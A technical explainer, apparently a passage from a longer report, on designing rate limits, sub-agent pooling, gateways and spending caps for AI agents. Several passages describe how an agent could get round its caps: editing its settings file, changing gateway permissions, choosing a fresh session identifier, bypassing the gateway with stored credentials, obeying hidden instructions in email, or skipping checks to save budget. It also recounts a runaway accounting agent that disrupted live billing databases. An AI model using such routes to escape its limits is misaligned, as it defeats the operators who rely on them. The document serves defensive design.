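Under those defaults, the 500-file correction fails. The operator can allow five pull requests of 100 files or one of 500. The total is the same, but with five, the maintainers can accept or reject each one separately, and they may catch the wrong name in the first. The limit in kilobytes has a related use, because a count of files doesn't distinguish 100 one-word corrections from 100 complete rewrites.

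### Separate allowances for different actions

GitHub also gives each type of action its own maximum. The agent has no permission to change anything. It submits requests, and a separate job with the necessary permission carries out those that pass its checks. By default, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, one run may open one issue (a report or task for the project), post one comment, merge one pull request, make five calls that add labels and close ten pull requests. GitHub's *Example*, a walkthrough of automated maintenance, explains that the operator must declare each type of action in advance and that the system blocks all others. If the operator declares nothing, however, the agent may still open one issue.

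These maximums apply to each run, so they limit the rate of actions only if something also limits how often runs start. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes an optional limit on runs, such as five an hour for each user. With a maximum of ten closures a run, one user's runs could then close up to 50 pull requests an hour. By default, the limit on runs exempts everyone with write access to the project, and they are the people most likely to start a run.

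Separate allowances for each type of action let an operator be generous with labels and strict with merges. But an agent can often reach the same end through more than one type of action. If an operator enables comments, new issues, comments on lines of code and replies to those comments, the defaults permit 1 + 1 + 10 + 10, or 22 posts in a run. An operator who sees "one comment" might not expect that. To limit the total number of posts, the operator would need one allowance shared by all four types.

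Du and colleagues use fewer and broader categories. For each task, *RATION* counts all tool calls, calls that write or execute, and tokens, and compares each count with its own threshold. In their example, an attacker plants an instruction in a log file that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. The agent has permission for every restart, and only the running count shows that the service never stays up.

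*RATION* also takes limits from the user's own words, such as at most $200 per transfer or at most three emails. The first limit still allows ten transfers of $200, and the second doesn't restrict how many people receive each email. In general, a cap on a count limits the total effect only if something else limits the effect of each item. Amazon describes the same problem as in the transfer example, with an agent that places a series of orders, each too small to need approval. Its solution is a rule that adds up spending over a session and blocks the order that would push the total over the limit.

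### Whose actions the limiter adds together

The narrowest scope in common use is the session, which runs from the user's request to the end of the task. *RATION* and Amazon's spending rule both count per session. The count restarts at zero with each new session, so a user who submits the same task five times gives the agent five allowances.

Many services count usage by API key, the secret string a program uses to identify itself. Keys are convenient because every request includes one. But a company can hold many keys, and ten agents can share a single key, in which case one runaway agent can use up the allowance all ten share.

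Amazon's gateway can use a customer's existing login system to add up what each user's agents consume across the tools and models behind it. This total can reveal a user whose five agents each stay within a modest limit but together use too much. It doesn't include traffic that bypasses the gateway. A cap on the whole organization's total covers more activity, but it has to be large enough for everyone's legitimate work, so a single agent can do a great deal of harm without exceeding it.

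Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle parts of its task, can multiply a cap without breaking it. Suppose each agent may delete ten messages a minute, and the mailbox agent divides its 1,000 messages among 20 sub-agents. Together they can delete

20 × 10 = 200 messages a minute,

and if every message is marked for deletion they finish in five minutes, where one agent would have needed 100. An owner who takes three minutes to notice and stop them loses 600 messages, not 30. Every sub-agent has kept to its cap throughout.

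With a pooled cap, all 20 sub-agents share the same ten deletions a minute. Each then averages one every two minutes, and starting more sub-agents doesn't allow more deletions. But one fast sub-agent can use the whole allowance and leave the others waiting. To prevent this, the operator can also cap each sub-agent at, say, two deletions a minute, so that at least five get a share when all are busy.

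The limiter can maintain a pool only if it can identify which agents belong together. The simplest way is to give every sub-agent the identifier of the original task and count its actions under that identifier. This works when one program starts all the sub-agents, but it fails if a sub-agent hands work to another company's agent or logs in to a service with different credentials.

The multiplication is worse when sub-agents start sub-agents of their own. GitHub warns of a workflow that starts three agents, each of which starts three more. The fourth generation would have 81 agents, which could take 810 actions a minute at ten each. GitHub therefore lets a run assign work to only one other agent by default, which makes growth linear, and adds a ten-second delay between assignments where the operator allows several. Its documentation is inconsistent about the default maximum for a related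 action, triggering another workflow. *Rate Limiting Controls* gives one and *Safe Outputs* gives three, so an operator who cares about the difference should set the number explicitly.

Websites usually can't tell which of their visitors are agents working for the same person. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each request from an agent name the agent, the person it represents and its purpose, so that sites that now block agents outright can limit their rates instead. A site could then add together the actions of all the agents acting for one person. The paper compares these details to the label browsers send to identify themselves. A program can put anything in that label, and an agent could misstate its details in the same way, so without some form of verification the proposal would help only with honest agents.

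Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three AI laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, an average of fewer than 700 per account, in order to train their own models on the replies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later, larger case, attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. These exchanges peaked at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

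At that peak, each account averaged roughly 860 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds, which a customer running a coding agent could plausibly use. To cut the total from the same 3,500 accounts to 1 percent of the peak, Anthropic would have had to limit each one to fewer than nine exchanges a day, making the service useless to ordinary customers. So per-account limits did not bound the total, and no limit that customers could tolerate would have. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them and act against all of them together, which widens the scope beyond single accounts after the fact.

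These people were evading a limit on purpose, and a company's own mailbox agent is unlikely to open 3,500 accounts. But for accounts and sub-agents alike, a cap on each one limits their combined actions only if something also limits how many there are.

An operator can sometimes avoid the problem by counting actions at the target. If the mail service allows ten deletions a minute from a mailbox, that limit holds however many agents, keys or accounts send the requests. This works well when the harm falls on one thing that the operator controls. It does little against an agent that sends one unwanted message to each of 10,000 people, because each mailbox receives only one.

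### A procedure for choosing

For a cap meant to give a person time to intervene, the choice of unit and scope can go in this order.

1. Write down the harm in its own units, such as messages deleted, people emailed or files changed. If the list has several entries, give each its own allowance, and put actions that could substitute for one another under the same one.
2. Find the software that every such effect must pass through and that can count it beforehand. For a mailbox this is probably the mail service, and for code it may be the job that publishes the changes. Put the limiter there.
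3. If nothing can count the effects, count calls, but limit what one call can do. A "delete" tool that accepts at most 20 messages, capped at two calls a minute, allows at most 40 deletions a minute. Block any shell or code tool that offers a way around it.
4. Add together everything that could cause the harm before the supervisor can stop it. Usually this means the agent with all its sub-agents, or every request that reaches the same target. If the scope is an account or a key, limit how many of them one party can have.
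5. Have the agent do a harmless version of the job one item at a time, then in a batch, then in a loop, and then with 20 sub-agents. If the limiter records different totals for the same work, change the unit or the scope before choosing a number.

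## How rate limiters work and how model providers use them

Suppose the mailbox's owner limits deletions to 60 a minute, counted across the agent and all its sub-agents. The limiter still needs a rule for deciding whether to allow the next deletion, because two limiters with the same rate can allow very different bursts.

### Four ways to count

The simplest limiter uses a fixed window. To allow 60 actions a minute, it counts each action, refuses any more once the count reaches 60, and resets the count to zero at the start of the next minute. This takes very little memory, but the reset erases all record of recent actions. An agent can delete 60 messages in the last second before noon and 60 more in the first second after it, for a total of 120 in two seconds, without exceeding the limit in either minute.

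Google limits daily requests to its Gemini models using a fixed window that resets at midnight Pacific time. A customer allowed 1,000 requests a day could therefore send 2,000 in the minutes around midnight if the separate per-minute limit permitted it.

A sliding window removes this fault. The limiter stores the time of every action it allows. When a request arrives, the limiter discards times more than 60 seconds old, counts the rest and allows the request if there are fewer than 60. No 60-second period can then contain more than 60 actions. AlphaStar's caps used sliding windows, and Google's spending-rate limits also use them.

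Storing the time of every action takes a lot of memory when a service has many users, so some limiters estimate the count from two fixed windows. Twenty seconds into a minute, such a limiter adds two-thirds of the previous minute's count to the current minute's count. The estimate is accurate if the earlier actions were evenly spread, but not if they came in a burst. Under a limit of 60 actions per minute, an agent that took 60 actions in the last second of one minute could take 20 more in the first 20 seconds of the next, for a total of 80 in 21 seconds.

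Even an exact sliding window permits all 60 actions in one second, followed by a long wait. A token bucket lets the operator set the burst and the long-run rate separately. Each action uses credits from the bucket, which holds up to b credits and refills at r credits a second.

```
credits = b                      # start with a full bucket
last = now()

when a request arrives with cost c:
    t = now()
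    credits = min(b, credits + r * (t - last))
    last = t
    if credits >= c:
        credits = credits - c
        allow the action
    else:
        refuse the action
```

An action usually uses c = 1 credit, but the operator can set c higher for a larger action, such as 20 credits for a call that deletes 20 messages. The bucket must be able to hold enough credits for the largest action, or the limiter will always refuse it.

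With b = 20 and r = 1, an agent that has been idle can delete 20 messages at once and then one a second. The most it can do in any period of t seconds is

b + rt.

The bucket holds at most b credits at the start of a period of length t and gains at most rt during it. Each action uses one credit, so an agent can take at most b + rt actions in that period. For this agent, that is 20 + 60 = 80 actions in a minute, though people would probably describe its limit by the long-run rate, "60 a minute". To cap every minute at 60 actions while still allowing a burst of 20, the operator would have to slow the refill to 40 credits a minute.

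The table shows the most that each limiter allows when its long-run rate is 60 a minute.

| Limiter | In any second | In any minute | In any hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 120 | 120 | 3,660 |
| Sliding window | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Token bucket, b = 20 | 21 | 80 | 3,620 |
| Token bucket, b = 60 | 61 | 120 | 3,660 |

The limiters barely differ over an hour, but they differ by a factor of almost six over a second, which is the scale that matters for a person to catch a mistake early.

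Anthropic's API uses a token bucket that refills continuously up to the customer's maximum. If the bucket holds a full minute's allowance, a customer limited to 60 requests a minute could send 120 in one minute. But Anthropic warns that it may enforce that limit as one request a second, which implies a much smaller bucket. Customers therefore can't work out the largest possible burst from the stated rate alone.

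A concurrency limit caps the number of actions in progress at once. Each action takes a slot when it begins and frees it when it ends, and the limiter refuses new actions while every slot is full. The maximum rate is the number of slots divided by the time each action takes. With five slots, an agent can run 30 ten-minute research jobs an hour, or 50 deletions a second if each takes a tenth of a second. Concurrency limits therefore protect servers from long jobs but hardly slow down an agent that does damage through short actions.

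A limit's name can be unclear about what it counts. The AgentCore gateway from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a limit on "connections". AWS's *Rate limit metrics* defines this as the number of requests in progress at once, while AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes it as the number of new connections opened per second. Operators who rely on either definition should test the limit.

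### Why several windows work better than one

A limit over a single short window, such as one action a second, blocks harmless bursts, but a limit over a single long window allows harmful ones. With two limits, such as 10 deletions in any 5 seconds and 60 in any minute, the agent can clear a small batch quickly but can't keep up that pace. DeepMind limited AlphaStar's actions over four windows at once for the same reason.

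Combining a short-term limit with a longer-term one is sometimes redundant. If the limiter allows N₁ actions in a short window T₁ and N₂ in a longer window T₂, the longer-term limit has an effect only when N₂ is less than N₁ × T₂/T₁. For example, a limit of 10 actions in 5 seconds allows 120 a minute, so adding a limit of 60 a minute restricts the agent further. If the short-term limit is 5 actions in 5 seconds, the agent is already held to 60 a minute and the longer-term limit has no effect.

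The AgentCore gateway allows an action only if it is within every limit that applies. AWS offers request limits only per second or per minute, and even a limit of one request a minute allows 1,440 a day. An operator who wants an hourly or daily limit on an agent's actions has to enforce it elsewhere.

### What happens to an action over the limit

Model providers refuse requests over the limit and return an error. Refusal suits agents fairly well, because the program that runs the tools can pass the error to the model, showing that the message is still in the mailbox.

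Dropping an action without telling the agent is riskier. DeepMind's software did this with some of AlphaStar's actions, but AlphaStar observed the game again a moment later and could detect that its units had not moved. An agent that deletes emails without checking the mailbox afterward might report 1,000 deletions when the limiter allowed only 60.

A queue delays actions instead of preventing them. In the ordinary loop, where the model waits for each result, the queue rarely holds more than a few calls and only slows the agent down, but a script can fill it much faster. If a script asks to delete 1,000 messages from a spam folder and the queue releases ten deletions a minute, the last one happens 100 minutes after the agent chose it, even if the owner has since moved that message out of the folder. Stopping the agent doesn't stop the queue, so anyone who intervenes has to clear the queue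 too. But the owner can also read the queue and cancel actions in it, which makes it work partly like a fixed delay.

The limiter can also pause the agent and alert a person, since reaching the limit may be the first sign that something is wrong. OpenAI similarly recommends that developers who build products on its models set a usage limit for each user and consider a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds it. Each pause requires someone's attention, so if the agent reaches the limit in ordinary work, people will soon learn to click "continue" without checking.

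For a cap meant to support oversight, pausing is usually the best response. Refusal is the next best, provided that somebody sees the refusals, because a refusal that only the agent receives slows it down without alerting anyone.

### Retries and half-finished tasks

Programs usually retry refused requests, which can turn a small overload into a large one. Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second and 120 arrive. It refuses 20, and their senders all try again a second later, along with 120 new requests. The service now receives 140 and refuses 40. In the tenth second it receives 300 requests, although only 120 of them are new. If new requests then fall to 90 a second, the service still needs another 20 seconds to clear the backlog.

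The standard remedy is exponential backoff, in which a program waits longer after each failure before retrying, for example 1 second, then 2, then 4. Programs also add a small random delay, called jitter, so they don't all retry at the same moment. When a server's response includes a wait time, OpenAI advises treating it as a minimum and adding jitter.

Backoff can still be too short. A program that waits 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds between attempts makes six attempts in 31 seconds, and all six may fail if it has already used up its allowance for the minute. AWS therefore recommends that customers who reach a per-minute quota keep retrying for at least a full minute. OpenAI counts failed requests toward the limit, and its *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* warns that constant resending can prolong the problem.

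Retries also multiply when several layers of software make them. If OpenAI's software library tries each request three times, and the developer's program calls the library three times, one request becomes nine. OpenAI warns developers about these nested retry loops. An agent's model adds another layer because it can repeat a failed tool call. Three attempts by the model would bring the total to 27.

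A rate limiter can cause damage by refusing an action partway through a task. For example, an agent might move messages to another account by copying each one and then deleting the original. If the limiter refuses the deletion, the owner has an extra copy, but if the agent deletes first and the limiter refuses the copy, the owner may lose the message. The operator can require the agent to copy first, or deduct the credits for both steps before the agent starts either. Giving "restore" its own allowance also helps, because an agent that has used up its credits on mistaken deletions can then still undo them.

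Retrying a refused request can't duplicate the action, because the action never happened. After a timeout, the program may not know whether the action happened, and retrying could send the same email twice. Many services prevent this by accepting a unique identifier with each action and ignoring repeats. When replies arrive piece by piece, OpenAI advises against automatically resending a request after an error if the program has already used part of the reply. An agent might already have acted on that part.

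### The limits that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set

All three companies limit both requests and tokens. A customer who runs out of either has to wait, even with plenty of the other left.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measures | Requests and tokens, per minute and per day | Requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute | Requests per minute and per day, input tokens per minute |
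| Whose use counts together | The organization and each project | The organization, with optional lower limits for parts of it | The project |
| Main paid tiers | Build, Launch, Grow | Start, Build, Scale | Tiers 1, 2 and 3 |
| What moves a customer up | Total credit purchases | Usage history and account standing | Total spending and time since first payment |
| Error code at the limit | 429 | 429 | 429 |

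The limits are high. Anthropic allows 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Start tier. On the Scale tier, it allows 13,000 requests, 4 million input tokens and 800,000 output tokens. For most agents, the token limits matter more than the request limit. If each reply on the Start tier uses 100 output tokens and each request adds at most 500 input tokens that count toward the limit, the customer can make 1,000 requests a minute, a quarter of the request limit.

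Providers differ in how they count tokens toward a limit. By default, Anthropic leaves out input that it has already processed and stored in a cache. This helps agents in particular, because they send much the same instructions and history with every request. With a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute and 80 percent of its input from the cache, a customer can process 10 million a minute. The length of a reply isn't known in advance. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them, while OpenAI counts the larger of its own estimate and the maximum length that the customer has set, so setting the maximum too high uses up the allowance on text the model never writes. The AgentCore gateway estimates the input, lets the request through and records the true total afterwards, so use can temporarily exceed the limit.

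OpenAI and Anthropic also limit how fast a customer's use may grow. Anthropic lets a customer's token use in each minute exceed their recent peak by a fixed amount, up to the ordinary limit. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI advises customers using more than a million input tokens a minute to increase their use by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. At that pace, tenfold growth takes about an hour and a half. A customer well under the ordinary limit can still have requests refused because their use grew too quickly.

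The code 429 is the web's standard signal for too many requests, and a line of data in the reply, called a header, often gives the number of seconds to wait. Google labels its 429 errors "RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED". OpenAI uses a different code, 503, when the model itself is overloaded. A program shouldn't treat every 429 as temporary. Anthropic also sends a 429 when a customer reaches the monthly spending cap for its tier, but that reply gives no waiting time, and retries will fail until the next month unless the customer obtains a higher limit.

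### Weekly limits on a coding agent

Subscribers to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have limits over much longer periods. Anthropic says they usually have one allowance that resets every five hours and another that resets every week. Both measure overall use, which depends on the model and the length of the conversation, and neither counts what the agent does to files.

Anthropic's weekly limits began on 28 August 2025, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic told subscribers in an email, reproduced by Stark Insider (2025), that some people were sharing accounts, reselling access or running Claude around the clock, and that this affected capacity for everyone. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 percent of users. Many developers objected that the company was punishing a large group for what a few had done.

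Anthropic has since adjusted the limits several times. It temporarily raised the weekly limits by 50 percent from 13 May (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). The company later said that from 14 September they would be 25 percent above the original level, a 17 percent cut from what subscribers then had. The software developer Manton Reece, who quoted the announcement, pointed out that this was bad news for subscribers (Reece, 2026). At the end of October, Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to Ultra, its $200-a-month plan, but did not change the weekly allowance (EconoTimes, *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers*, 2026).

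A weekly allowance limits total use, and the five-hour limit spread that use out over the week. Removing the five-hour limit makes sense if the purpose is to share capacity and Anthropic has enough, but it would be an odd choice if the purpose were to keep the agent slow enough for someone to watch.

The companies' stated reasons for their API limits fit the same pattern. Google names fair use, protection against abuse and system performance, which closely match OpenAI's three reasons. Anthropic names misuse, capacity, accidental overspending and fair sharing. None of the three lists human oversight of agents. OpenAI comes closest when it suggests a manual review, but that review concerns people who may be misusing a product, and the developer has to carry it out.

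### Where the limiter has to sit

An operator who wants a cap for oversight has to add one. The easiest way is to write "delete no more than ten messages a minute" in the agent's instructions, but that doesn't enforce the cap. The model may lose count, lack a reliable clock, or read an email with hidden instructions to hurry. A cap in a settings file has the same weakness if it relies on the model to obey it, or if the agent can edit the file. The file becomes a real control when a separate program enforces the cap and the agent has no permission to change the file.

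A gateway between the agent and its tools meets that condition because it can refuse a call regardless of the model's output. Amazon argues for AgentCore on these grounds, saying that controls belong in the infrastructure, outside the agent's code, where the agent can't reason its way around them. But a gateway can only refuse calls that go through it. If the mailbox agent also has the mail service's password and a tool that runs code, it can contact the service directly. The gateway should hold the password instead, and the mail service should reject requests from anywhere else.

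AWS introduced adjustable limits on the gateway in August 2026. The operator chooses how to group requests, for example by user, tool or model, and sets a rate for each group. *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* (2026) gives an example in which a group of users shares 100 requests a minute and no single user may make more than 20. For the mailbox, an operator could allow each user ten "delete" calls a minute and leave "read" unrestricted.

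That limit applies to the agent if the agent passes on the user's identity, because the gateway then counts its calls as the user's. If the agent logs in as itself, limits on particular users no longer apply, and AWS advises adding a limit on the agent's own identity.

The gateway can also serve as a crude shutdown switch, because a rate of zero blocks all matching requests. According to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*, a change takes up to 30 seconds to reach the servers, long enough for an agent with a cap of ten deletions a minute to delete five more messages. But an agent that manages a company's cloud systems might hold credentials that let it change the gateway's settings and raise its own cap, so the operator has to withhold that permission.

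A more serious limitation is that these limits fail open by default. If the limiting service is down, or the gateway can't determine which user or tool a request belongs to, the request goes through. AWS recommends rate limits for managing traffic but warns customers not to rely on them alone for security. Failing open is sensible for managing traffic, since a broken limiter would otherwise shut out every customer. A cap on deletions is safer if it fails closed, so that a limiter that can't count blocks all deletions until someone repairs it.

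AWS offers another way to count that is stricter in this respect. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that depend on what an agent has already done in a session, over a period of up to 24 hours. Any action that no rule permits is blocked, and requests without a session identifier fail. One example rule permits a sale of shares only if someone approved the same sale within the previous hour. An operator could produce the pause described earlier by writing one rule that permits the first ten deletions in an hour and another that permits more after an approval. As with other per-session limits, a new session restarts the count. The caller supplies the session identifier, so an agent that can choose its own identifier can reset its cap.

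The two mechanisms cover some of each other's gaps, because the gateway's limits persist across sessions but fail open, while the session rules deny by default but reset with each session. An operator who uses both should test them by trying to delete disposable messages from a second session after reaching the cap, in a request with no user identity, and through the mail service without the gateway. If any deletion succeeds, the agent can exceed its cap the same way.

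## Capping what an agent can spend

An accounting agent at a global financial-services company ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in under an hour, with no attacker involved. The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultants, and Churchill (2026) describes it in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The agent was sorting out anomalies in the company's ledger when it came to a record with a corrupted null value (a null marks missing data), and its formatting tool failed. It then tried one correction after another, making more than 15,000 expensive calls. It also disrupted live transactions, because it could write directly to the billing databases.

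### What would have stopped the loop

Over an hour, 15,000 calls average 250 a minute. At about $3.33 each, they cost about $833 a minute. The table uses these averages to estimate what the company would have lost in that hour under various limits. It assumes that each attempted correction took one call, that refused calls cost nothing and that the company had spent nothing earlier in the month.

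| Limit | First takes effect after | Loss in the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Halt after 5 failures on the same record | 1 second | $17 |
| $50 budget for the task | 4 seconds | $50 |
| Pause the agent at 60 calls in a minute | 14 seconds | $200 |
| $500 monthly hard cap | 36 seconds | $500 |
| Alert at $500, and a person who stops the agent 10 minutes later | 36 seconds | $8,833 |
| Refuse calls over 60 a minute but let the agent continue | 14 seconds | $12,000 |
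| 1,000 requests a minute | Never | $50,000 |
| $200,000 monthly hard cap | Never | $50,000 |

The last two rows use real limits. Anthropic allows customers on its Start tier at least 1,000 requests a minute for each current model, four times the speed of the loop. Customers on its Scale tier can spend $200,000 a month, enough for four such loops.

The limit on failures is the cheapest because it responds to the fault itself. It has to count failures on a record, though, because a limiter that only detects identical calls would miss an agent that varies each attempt. Churchill recommends checking a budget and a rate cap before every paid call, and having the agent stop and ask a person when it encounters an error it can't resolve.

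A cap on model spending might have stopped the loop later than the table suggests, because some of the $50,000 may have gone to other cloud services. If the model accounted for a tenth of the bill, a $500 cap at the model provider would have stopped it only after the company had spent $5,000 in total.

Budgets also catch loops that are too slow to trigger a rate cap. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, retells a story about four research agents that exchanged messages for eleven days and cost $47,000 before the monthly invoice arrived. The story had already passed through two other publications, so the figures may be unreliable. If they are right, the agents spent about $3 a minute, which could easily pass for ordinary work. A $500 budget would have stopped them in under three hours.

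### Alerts and hard caps

An alert helps only if somebody can respond before the agent spends much more. An alert at $500 would have kept the research agents' loss below $5,000 if someone had acted on it within a day, but the accounting agent would have spent that much in six minutes.

OpenAI lets customers set a monthly spending limit for an organization and for each project within it. The limit stops traffic only if the customer turns on "Enforce a hard limit". Reaching a project's limit stops only that project, while reaching the organization's limit stops every project. Traffic resumes when the new month begins or someone raises the limit.

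OpenAI's customers have not always been able to rely on these limits. In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a customer reported that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that project limits now only sent notifications, contrary to the documentation. In another thread, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a customer reported that a project with a $1,000 cap had reached $1,800. Others in the thread disagreed about whether hard caps had worked at all during the previous year. OpenAI's current documentation clearly states that hard caps work, but an operator can check by setting a $1 cap on a test project and trying to exceed it.

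Anthropic gives each of its three main tiers a monthly spending cap ($500, $1,000 or $200,000), and customers can set lower limits for the organization or for a workspace, which is similar to an OpenAI project. When a customer reaches a limit they set, Anthropic usually returns error 400, the web's code for a faulty request, so a program may report a bug when the real problem is the spending limit. A limit on the default workspace may miss some usage, including sessions of the agents that Anthropic hosts, but the organization's limit counts those sessions.

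Anthropic offers a gateway for companies whose developers share one login to a model provider. It caps each developer's spending by day, week or month. An organization-wide cap sets the default limit for each person rather than a shared total, so 100 developers under a $500 monthly cap could together spend $50,000 a month.

Google's caps can be narrower. Digital Matters' comparison of the three providers, *AI API Spending Limits* (2026), found that a spending cap in Google Cloud's billing system covers one service in one project. An agent that pays for several services would need a cap on each.

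A spending cap enforced by the provider also limits losses from stolen access. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reports that criminals hijack companies' access to AI models and resell it, leaving some victims with bills of more than $100,000 for a single day. A budget inside the agent's program would not count that usage, because the thieves don't use the program.

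### Why spending passes a hard cap

Before each request, Anthropic's gateway compares the developer's spending so far with the cap. It adds the cost of the request only after the response, when the token count is available, so it checks any request that arrives in the meantime against the old total. If an agent is one cent below its cap and starts ten calls at once, all ten go through, and the overshoot can be almost as large as their combined cost.

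A single run can also go well over a small limit. In tests reported in *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026), a one-cent ceiling stopped two runs only after their estimated costs had reached about 48 and 40 cents. Bartak's test plan had called the ceiling a reservation, but he acknowledges that it only stopped the runs after they had crossed it.

Slow recording makes the overshoot larger. The accounting agent spent about $14 a second, so a 30-second delay in recording would have cost about $417, and a five-minute delay about $4,167. The usage that gets past OpenAI's hard limits is probably small for most customers, but it depends on how fast the agent spends. A rate cap is useful alongside a budget because it limits how much the agent can spend before its spending is recorded.

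Like Amazon's AgentCore gateway, Anthropic's gateway fails open by default. It lets requests through when it can't reach the database that holds the spending totals, but the operator can set it to block them instead.

### Reserving the cost first

A system can keep parallel calls from together exceeding a spending cap by reserving the most each call could cost before it starts, then releasing whatever is unspent when it finishes.

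```
before a call that could cost at most m:
    in one indivisible step:
        if spent + reserved + m <= budget:
            reserved = reserved + m
            allow the call
        else:
            refuse the call

when the call ends with actual cost a:
    reserved = reserved - m
    spent = spent + a
```

The check and the reservation have to be one step. Otherwise two calls could both find the last dollar free and both take it.

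For a call to a model, the operator can work out m from the length of the input and the maximum length set for the reply. Take a model that costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the prices that Anthropic's gateway assumes for a model it doesn't recognize. A call with 100,000 input tokens and a reply of at most 20,000 tokens can cost

100,000 × $5/1,000,000 + 20,000 × $25/1,000,000 = $0.50 + $0.50 = $1.00.

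Suppose an agent with $5 left starts ten of these calls at once, and each reply is only 4,000 tokens long, so each call costs $0.60. A limiter that only compares past spending with the budget allows all ten. Together they cost $6, which is $1 more than the agent had left. With replies of the maximum length, they would have cost $10.

With reservations, the first five calls reserve the whole $5 and the other five wait. When the first five finish, they have spent $3, and the limiter releases the other $2. Two more calls then run and bring the total to $4.20. The remaining $0.80 is too little to reserve for an eighth call, so the agent completes seven calls and stays within its budget.

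Without the budget's safety margin, the agent could have afforded eight calls at $0.60. A lower limit on reply length would waste less of the budget but might cut some replies short. Reserving the average cost instead would allow more calls, but the agent could then overspend if several calls cost more than average.

Reservations are harder for tools whose price is unknown in advance, such as a database search priced by the amount of data it scans. The operator can set a maximum price for the tool, if the service enforces one, or require approval. When a call times out, the limiter should keep the reservation until it receives the actual cost, because the provider may still charge for the work. Anthropic's gateway has a similar safeguard. If a program cuts off a reply before the final token count arrives, the gateway charges an estimate for the text already sent, so an agent can't avoid its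 cap by abandoning calls early.

### When a cap stops useful work

A hard cap can stop an agent with an unusually large job as well as a runaway one. OpenAI warns that its hard limits can interrupt production traffic, meaning the services that a company's customers are using. One agent can also use up a cap that other programs share. On Anthropic's Build tier, the accounting loop would have reached the $1,000 monthly cap in 72 seconds. Every other program using the company's account would then have stopped until the next month, unless Anthropic raised the limit. A lower cap on the agent's own workspace would have stopped only the programs in that workspace.

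Like a rate limiter, a budget can stop an agent between two steps that belong together, such as a debit and the matching credit. The operator can reserve the cost of both steps in advance, and can also set a threshold below the cap at which the agent finishes what it is doing but starts nothing new. The agent should also save its progress, so that a person who raises the cap doesn't pay for the same work twice.

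The right spending limit depends on how often it would stop legitimate jobs. Suppose a company runs 1,000 jobs a month that usually cost $20 each, and caps each job at $60. If ten legitimate jobs a month reach the cap and have to restart from scratch, the cap wastes $600 a month. It pays for itself if it prevents one $50,000 runaway loop every seven years, not counting the time people spend restarting jobs.

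Operators need records of their own jobs to do this calculation. Anthropic publishes no estimate of the cost per task for Claude Tag, its agent for the workplace chat service Slack. It suggests that customers start with a monthly limit they are comfortable with and adjust it after looking at actual use. The agent posts a warning in the channel where it is working when spending passes 75 percent of the limit, and another at 90 percent. Anthropic's *Spend Limits API* also lets members of an organization request a higher limit, so when they reach the cap, an administrator can decide whether the work is worth more money.

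### Agents that pay for things

An agent that shops can lose far more in one action than it spends on model tokens. Payment companies therefore attach conditions to the permission they give an agent, typically a maximum amount, a payee and an expiry.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. It relies on mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of the user's instructions, so that shops and banks can detect any alteration. Users who are present sign the final basket, while those who will be away sign an intent mandate beforehand, with price limits and other conditions, and the agent buys when it finds an offer that meets them. The original specification gave the intent mandate an expiry time and let the user list the permitted merchants.

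The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the same month, gave narrower permission. Its specification for delegated payments described a credential for one purchase, tied to a maximum amount, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time. The card networks had announced their own programs, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, that April. Both give the agent a substitute for the card number, and Visa said cardholders would be able to set spending limits and conditions.

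Suppose the owner of the mailbox lets the agent spend up to $60 on printer ink, at either of two shops, before Friday. If an email with hidden instructions tells the agent to pay an attacker's invoice, the payment fails because the attacker isn't one of the two shops. A credential stolen a month later is useless because it has expired. But the agent can still buy the wrong cartridge from the right shop. The list of payees also protects much less if one shop is a marketplace where anyone, including the attacker, can sell.

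A $60 limit has to apply to the total of all purchases, or the permission has to expire after one purchase. The payment system, not the model, also has to check that the final price, including delivery, is within the limit.

Card payments already have a form of reservation. When a bank approves a purchase, it usually reduces the customer's available balance immediately, even though the money moves later. Ten simultaneous purchases therefore can't all draw on the same $60, if the bank checks them against the agent's limit and not just the card's overall limit.

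### Where price is a poor guide to harm

A spending cap weights each action by its price. If the harm an action does is never more than k times its price, then a budget of B dollars limits the total harm to

k × B.

For purchases, k is often about 1, because the owner usually can't lose more on a useless order than it cost. A budget is then a much better safeguard than a cap on the number of actions, which counts a $5 order the same as a $5,000 order. But if a harmful action is free, no value of k is large enough, and the budget doesn't limit the harm.

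Most agents cost money to run, if only for the model, so every action has a small price. At two cents a reply and five deletions per reply, the mailbox agent can delete all 1,000 messages for $4. A budget low enough to prevent that would also stop it from sorting the mail. A budget cap also protects less as models get cheaper, because the same amount pays for more actions.

A tight budget could even make an agent more dangerous if the agent knows how much it has left. Reading a message before deleting it uses tokens, and so does checking the result. An agent trying to finish within its budget might skip both, since the deletion uses none of the budget. This would be a form of reallocation, in which the cap reduces the agent's precautions without reducing its harmful actions.

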